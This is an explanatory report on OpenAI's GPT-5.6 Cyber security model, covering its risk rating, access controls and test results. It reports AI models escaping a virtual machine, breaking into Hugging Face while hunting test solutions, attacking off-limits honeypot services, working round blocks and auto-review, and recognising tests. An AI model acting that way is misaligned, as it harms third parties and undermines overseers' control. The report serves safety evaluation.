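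Attackers can learn from a public fix, as Sol did in *FrontierCyber*, and *Aftershock* (2026) reports similar results for phones. Android uses the Linux kernel, but phone makers can take time to pass on its fixes. The researchers found that AI agents could turn public Linux fixes into Android exploits for hundreds of dollars each. They recommend treating each public fix as a sign that attacks may follow and getting it to phones much sooner.

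The patches also have to work. A bad one can break the program or leave the flaw open while everyone believes it is fixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what AI models can do in vulnerability research, finds that independent evidence confirms that they can discover and validate flaws, but evidence that they can check patches comes mostly from the developers' own reports. It therefore describes repair as the least measured part of the field.

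The best figure in the survey comes from Defense Factory, an automated system that OpenAI runs for its partners: developers later withdrew 0.53% of its fixes. That rate includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A patch that failed to fix a flaw could stay in place until an attacker or another researcher tried the exploit again.

The number of flaws repaired would measure GPT-5.6 Cyber's benefit to defenders better than the number found. In August, OpenAI did not say how many of the mobile, database or kernel flaws had been repaired.

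### What customers reported

OpenAI gave some customers early access to GPT-5.6 Cyber and quoted one of them in its August post. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said the model had in under a day finished work that earlier models had failed to resolve over "weeks of intermittent effort". He also found it better at keeping track of complicated problems and judging what an exploit could do in practice, and said its lower refusal rate helped researchers keep their momentum.

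Atkinson is an expert describing his own firm's work, and his praise covers the model's skill as well as its refusals. But OpenAI chose the quotation for its product announcement, where a customer whose trial went badly would be unlikely to appear. Atkinson does not name the task or the earlier models. If those models included GPT-5.5-Cyber but not Sol, the improvement might have come from the new general model that GPT-5.6 Cyber is built on.

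The time comparison is also less rigorous than it sounds. "Intermittent" effort over several weeks could mean a few days of work or only a few hours. The researchers may also have learned from the failed attempts how to give the new model better instructions. A fair comparison would randomly assign a number of unsolved tasks to GPT-5.6 Cyber or Sol and give both models the same instructions and the same amount of time. OpenAI and SpecterOps have not reported such a comparison.

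Few accounts of GPT-5.6 Cyber were published outside OpenAI, partly because so few people could use it. In the most detailed, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer with preview access challenged the model to break out of the virtual machine the engineer would normally use to contain an AI agent. The model escaped three times, first through publicly known flaws and finally, after the engineer had updated the software, through several previously unknown ones.

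This supports OpenAI's claim that the model can find new flaws in real software. It also shows why slow fixes matter. For the second attempt, the engineer installed every available update, but the model used published flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the packages that users install. It worked for hours without help and abandoned approaches that failed.

Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI and got its access through that project, so it is not a disinterested source. Its account is still more useful than the SpecterOps quotation because it describes the task and the computer, which lets other approved users repeat the test. The engineer tried only one model on one machine. Running the same challenge with Sol would show whether the special training made any difference.

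## Why OpenAI rated it High and not Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High, one level below Critical, its highest risk rating, even though the model can escape from a virtual machine through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the ratings, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stealing the online shop's customer list would fall far short of that threshold, but an attack that shut down hospitals across a country might meet it.

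### The two thresholds

For cybersecurity, a model reaches a threshold if it has either of the two abilities listed for it:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| The other ability | Automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks | Finding zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and writing working exploits for them, without human help |
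| When OpenAI needs safeguards | Before release | During development as well as before release |

The thresholds differ mainly in how well protected the targets are and how much help the model needs.

Neither rating forbids a release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the test for release as whether the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to The Decoder, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. A Critical model needs protection earlier than a High one because it could do damage before release, either by acting on its own or by being stolen and misused.

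When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it had not decided which safeguards a Critical model would need, and its policy was to halt further development of such a model until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the revision, points out this gap. It also expresses moderate concern about the cybersecurity thresholds and notes that the framework says almost nothing about the tests behind a rating. The definitions also leave room for judgement, since OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong their defences must be.

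### What OpenAI found in August

OpenAI wrote in its August post that it had tested GPT-5.6 Cyber before release and given it the same High rating as GPT-5.6 Sol. It said Cyber had improved on Sol at some of the specialised tasks in its training, "but not sufficiently to reach our Critical threshold".

OpenAI did not name the tests behind this rating or say how far the model fell below the Critical threshold. It also did not connect the rating to the four benchmark comparisons in the same post.

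OpenAI published much more about how it rated Astra. By September it had retired two tests it used to check for High, because models scored too high on them for the results to be informative. It tested Astra on harder benchmarks and had experts try the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It has not said whether experts assessed GPT-5.6 Cyber this way.

The flaws OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Cyber allow a rough check on the rating. They can be set beside the findings that OpenAI gave on 1 September as grounds for rating Astra Critical:

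| Part of the Critical definition | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Many hardened, critical systems | Flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, a mobile operating system, a database and a kernel | Flaws in a browser and an operating system, and two more in V8 during a benchmark |
| Working exploits for zero-days | A chain that escaped V8's own sandbox, and another that gave a phone app more control | A chain that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that turned an ordinary user into an administrator |
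| No human help | OpenAI does not say how much its researchers helped | OpenAI concluded that nobody had to guide each step |

GPT-5.6 Cyber appears to have found flaws in at least as wide a range of systems as Astra did, but Astra's browser attack went further because it also escaped the outer sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. The last row is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Cyber's unaided escape in the Trail of Bits experiment matches part of the Critical definition, but it involved one machine, and the definition requires success against many systems.

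The results on AISI's Zero Energy range make the High rating more plausible. The range resembles the targets in the Critical definition, and Astra could break into it but Sol could not. GPT-5.6 Cyber was probably closer to Sol, but nobody has published a Zero Energy result for it.

Tests that find no Critical abilities also do not prove that a model lacks them. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI warns that its tests give only a lower bound on ability, and that longer runs, further training or better tools could bring out more. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Cyber, whose users are specialists with good reason to get as much out of the model as they can.

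### The promised system card

OpenAI normally publishes a system card with a major model, reporting how it tested the model and what risks it found. It promised one for GPT-5.6 Cyber, with further evaluations, "at a later date". OpenAI appears not to have published a separate card by early December, almost four months after the release.

OpenAI did link to a system card for GPT-6 Cyber when it announced the model on 5 November. The results published with GPT-6 Cyber include some for GPT-5.6 Cyber, such as its 32.1% on ExploitGym. These scores help to compare the two models, but they don't explain why OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High in August. To explain that, OpenAI would have to say which tests it used before the release, what result would have counted as Critical and how the model did.

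The missing system card matters more because few outsiders can test GPT-5.6 Cyber themselves. For Astra, OpenAI published its main evidence two days before the release and the system card on release day.

### Why Astra waited and GPT-5.6 Cyber did not

On Friday 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. The following Monday, it released GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer hacking requests. The Next Web acknowledged that the release looked like a reversal but argued that it was consistent with the pause, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber below Critical and could not yet say the same of Astra.

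OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, but on 7 August it had not concluded that Astra had them. It had reached this view the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments, and was still testing.

Some reports made OpenAI's decision look like a response to a confirmed danger, when the company was acting on a possibility. Axios wrote on 10 August that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing". Jungco repeated this, crediting Axios, but capitalized "Critical", which made it look like a formal rating. Astra did get that rating three weeks later, so the reports were right about the model but early.

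OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had Critical abilities, which is the more cautious way to use a threshold. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions. If it had waited for proof, it would have continued working on a model with Critical abilities under safeguards meant for a less capable one.

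The delay had another cause besides the rating. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* treats the break-in and the possible Critical rating as separate concerns. It also reports that the stricter security requirements applied to work on other cyber models, so GPT-5.6 Cyber may have had some of the same protection inside OpenAI.

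OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards the company had added, including encrypting stored copies of the model, testing its behaviour before staff could use it, and monitoring its work after release. The version for general users could review and patch code, but OpenAI said the model would refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's more advanced security skills.

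In November, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that refuses less. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that it was built on Astra and also rated Critical. A Critical rating would therefore not have permanently blocked the release of GPT-5.6 Cyber, but it would probably have delayed it by at least a few weeks, since OpenAI was still working out its safeguards for Critical models in August. The likely delay gave OpenAI a commercial reason to prefer the High rating, which is another reason to want the evidence behind it.

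### Skill, refusals and the stolen account

The rating describes what a model can do, and restricting GPT-5.6 Cyber to approved users does not make it less capable. The restrictions therefore cannot be the reason it is rated High and not Critical. If OpenAI lowered a rating whenever it limited access, the rating would no longer show how much protection the model needs or what someone could do with a stolen copy.

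Refusals should not lower a rating either, although they can lower a test score. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of questions about laboratory work, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The higher figure is deliberately cautious, since Astra might have got some of the questions it refused wrong.

GPT-5.6 Cyber therefore gives a useful check on Sol's rating. If Sol's refusals had been hiding Critical abilities, training it to refuse less should have exposed at least some of them. OpenAI still rated the retrained model High. If OpenAI's August tests were thorough, this suggests that Sol's refusals were not hiding much additional danger.

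But the rating measures skill separately from refusals, which also affect how useful a model is to a criminal. A model rated High that answers 95% of sensitive requests may be more useful to a criminal than a model rated Critical that refuses most of them.

Suppose a thief steals an account with access to GPT-5.6 Cyber and requests 100 exploits. If the model answers 95 of the requests and its exploits work as often as they did on ExploitGym in November, the thief gets about 30 that work. A version of Astra with fewer refusals solved 42.4% of the same benchmark. At that rate, the ordinary Astra would have to answer about 72 of the 100 requests to produce as many working exploits. It probably wouldn't, since it refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. These figures come from different tests, so they can't predict what a real thief would get, but they would have to be very wrong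 for Astra to give the thief more working exploits than GPT-5.6 Cyber.

But the calculation treats all exploits as equally harmful. An exploit for an old program on one server can do much less harm than a chain of exploits that takes over any computer whose user opens a web page. If a model cannot build that chain, a thief cannot get it from the model, even if the model never refuses. Refusals affect how many attacks a thief can get help with, but the model's skill limits how bad the worst one can be. That gives OpenAI a reason to put skill first in a policy about severe harm, although many smaller attacks can also add up to great damage.

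OpenAI relies on its access controls, not on the rating, to stop the thief. Under the framework, OpenAI must also judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and limiting access to trusted users counts as one kind of safeguard. The Next Web's claim that the framework "does not govern who gets the keys" is therefore true of the rating but not of the whole policy.

This answer is sound if the controls work, but OpenAI gave little evidence that they did. Before releasing Astra, it stated that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but it did not say this about GPT-5.6 Cyber in the August post. OpenAI also still planned to improve its monitoring in the weeks after the release, and the fault in its verification process that month showed that the identity checks could fail.

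Account checks also don't stop an honest user's model from attacking the wrong system. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI treats this as a separate route to severe harm. To prevent it, OpenAI has to train the model to stay within its limits, and it has to be able to stop the model quickly when it doesn't.

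## How often it went beyond its authorised targets

In August, OpenAI named misuse and misalignment as risks of running a model with reduced safeguards. Suppose an online shop hires a security firm to test its website. It would be misuse if someone at the firm had bad aims and used GPT-5.6 Cyber to rob the shop's customers. Misalignment would mean that the user kept to the agreement but the model exceeded its instructions, for example by breaking into the delivery company's computers after failing to get into the website.

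Vetting users helps only against misuse. A refusal could stop either misuse or the model going outside its authorised scope, but OpenAI trained many of the refusals out of GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the delivery company's safety depends more on the model staying within that scope.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking the ExploitGym test and looking for its solutions. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding one. They were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, but in a way it had not allowed.

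OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Cyber was not involved. The models that took part included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and for the test OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse security requests. GPT-5.6 Cyber is therefore closely related to one of them. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.6 Cyber was taking the same test at the time, so its absence is only weak evidence that it would have behaved better.

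The statement clearing GPT-5.6 Cyber continues, "nor are any other models planned for an upcoming release". This means that none of the models OpenAI planned to release had taken part, as the company had said more clearly on 28 July. Out of context, the words are easy to misread as saying that OpenAI planned no more releases, but it released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the August post.

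OpenAI also reported that Sol took two unsanctioned actions in an AISI test in late July, both involving real accounts or services outside the simulated networks. AISI thinks this may have happened partly because it told the agents which networks to attack but not how they could use the internet.

In a separate test by Irregular, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it. The model apparently misjudged which targets it was allowed to attack. Better isolation would have prevented the attack, but it is harder to deal with a model that knowingly goes beyond its authorised targets.

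### A test with a forbidden shortcut

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. A honeypot is a decoy that security staff set up to see who attacks it. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and hid a second flag in the supporting services around each target. The model may use these services but not attack them. Breaking into one takes real effort, about as much as one of ExploitGym's easier tasks.

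A model that keeps failing against its assigned target can therefore still get a flag by attacking an unauthorised one. OpenAI expects a well-behaved model not to do this, no matter how often it fails.

OpenAI published results for its general models in September. The results for the cyber models followed on 5 November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported them. The first figure for each cyber model comes from runs without the safety instructions that OpenAI provides for deployment.

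| Model | Published | Runs with an attack on an off-limits service | Out of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 55.4% | 554 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | November | 5.51% | About 55 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | 0.07% | About 1 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, with safety instructions | November | 0% | 0 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Cyber and Sol probably come from different conditions, which may explain why GPT-5.6 Cyber appears to have behaved ten times better. For the September test, OpenAI chose nearly impossible tasks, and Astra solved only 1.3% of them by legitimate means. Sol's figure also comes from runs at maximum reasoning effort. Riley does not say whether the November test used the same tasks or settings. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to carry out attacks more readily, so it would be surprising if that training had also made the model so much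 better at staying within its authorised targets.

The comparison between the two cyber models is more useful. Riley doesn't give the number of runs, but GPT-6 Cyber's rate rounds to 0.07%, which requires at least 1,334. If GPT-6 Cyber committed one violation in about 1,430 runs, its true rate could be as high as 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber's rate would still be about 14 times that. With the same number of runs, GPT-5.6 Cyber would have attacked an off-limits service in about 79 of them, far too many for the difference to be due to chance.

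If a team gave GPT-5.6 Cyber 20 jobs like those in the test, each with an independent 5.51% risk of a forbidden attack, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 68%. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate, it would be about 1.4%.

### Whether instructions would help

Riley reports the rate with safety instructions only for GPT-6 Cyber. The same figure for GPT-5.6 Cyber would be more useful, because that model had far more violations. GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell from 0.07% to zero with the instructions, but that could be a difference of one violation, which is too small to show that the instructions had any effect.

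Results for other models suggest that instructions could considerably reduce GPT-5.6 Cyber's violations. When OpenAI tested its general models on simulated office work, Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases. The figure fell to 8.0% when OpenAI gave Sol a policy on when to stop and ask for approval. The same proportional fall would cut GPT-5.6 Cyber's violations from about 55 per 1,000 runs to about 23.

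AISI found a larger effect when it tested Astra on simulated security tasks. Astra took malicious actions outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. These results don't measure how often GPT-5.6 Cyber does this, but they support OpenAI's advice to define the scope of each job.

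OpenAI tested Sol in situations where an access error or a content rule blocked its work. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, though most of the situations were low-stakes. It was much less likely to try to get round auto-review, the automatic check that OpenAI recommends to Daybreak customers. After auto-review denied an action, Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. If GPT-5.6 Cyber behaves similarly, auto-review should stop most overreach, provided the customer sets it up properly.

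### How far the result carries

OpenAI designed the honeypot test to tempt the models, so it exaggerates how often they would misbehave in easier work. Sol attacked a forbidden service more than half the time in that test. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Sol in a simulation, a monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in only 73 tasks, or about one in 740.

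Penetration testing probably falls between the two. Testers often fail at a well-defended target, and a client's network is full of other machines that might be easier to attack. But most jobs are not nearly impossible, and few have something both valuable and easy to attack right next to the target. OpenAI has not published a rate of scope violations by GPT-5.6 Cyber in real use, and its customers would struggle to calculate one, since they would need to notice every violation and count every job.

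The models may also recognise the test. OpenAI used another model to read Sol's and Astra's reasoning, and found that both often discussed how the test worked. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether its task was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how OpenAI had built the honeypot. GPT-5.6 Cyber may reason about the test too, because OpenAI built it on Sol.

This could shift the measured rate in either direction. The rate would be too low if the model behaves well because it detects the trap and predicts that it is being watched. But the model may instead treat the whole network as a toy and attack services that it would leave alone on a client's network, which would make the rate too high.

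OpenAI warns that the test used only two planted services, during unusually difficult tasks, so even a score of zero is weak evidence of how a model would behave in other work. The test also counts only attacks on those services, and a model could go beyond its task without attacking either one. For example, speculating about other agents could lead it to do so. In 43% of a sample of Sol's runs, the model speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. The figure for Astra was under 4%.

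AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution about low scores. It describes tests of whether a model would try to complete a security task by tampering with software that other people rely on. Astra, which had a perfect score on OpenAI's honeypot test, attacked forbidden targets more often than Sol did. In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce violations, Astra considered the scope every time and still often went beyond it.

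AISI simulated all the systems, switched off the filters that would normally block such activity, and could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour. Even so, the model that did better on one test of scope did worse on another. GPT-6 Cyber's large lead over GPT-5.6 Cyber may therefore be smaller or absent in other kinds of work. GPT-5.6 Cyber's rate could also be higher than 5.51% under another kind of temptation.

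### What OpenAI changed for GPT-6 Cyber

In its August post, OpenAI promised to prioritise alignment training and testing in later Daybreak releases. It then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its authorised scope.

GPT-6 Cyber also started from a better-behaved model. OpenAI had trained Astra on many examples of how its written rules for model behaviour apply in practice, including what common sense requires of an agent working on its own. It had also penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions whenever these came up during training on other tasks. OpenAI says it did not build honeypot training exercises to prepare Astra for this test. Astra's zero is therefore some evidence that the model had learned to generally leave forbidden targets alone, though AISI's results show that this did not hold everywhere.

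Most of GPT-6 Cyber's improvement on the honeypot test probably came from Astra, which had already scored zero in September. OpenAI then gave GPT-6 Cyber further security training and reduced its refusals, but its rate on the test stayed close to zero. A model can evidently become more willing to attack authorised targets without attacking many forbidden ones, so GPT-5.6 Cyber's higher rate was not an inevitable result of making it permissive.

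When OpenAI released Astra, it added monitoring that checks all of the model's tool use for signs of misalignment, using a system like the one it runs internally. In August, OpenAI promised better monitoring for GPT-5.6 Cyber but did not say whether this would look for models exceeding their scope as well as for dishonest users.

The honeypot results came almost three months after GPT-5.6 Cyber's release. Its first customers had OpenAI's advice on keeping the model within bounds, but no measurement of how often it might go beyond them. In the tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber attacked forbidden services almost 80 times as often as GPT-6 Cyber. Most Daybreak Red customers still had access only to the older model for the time being, because GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group.
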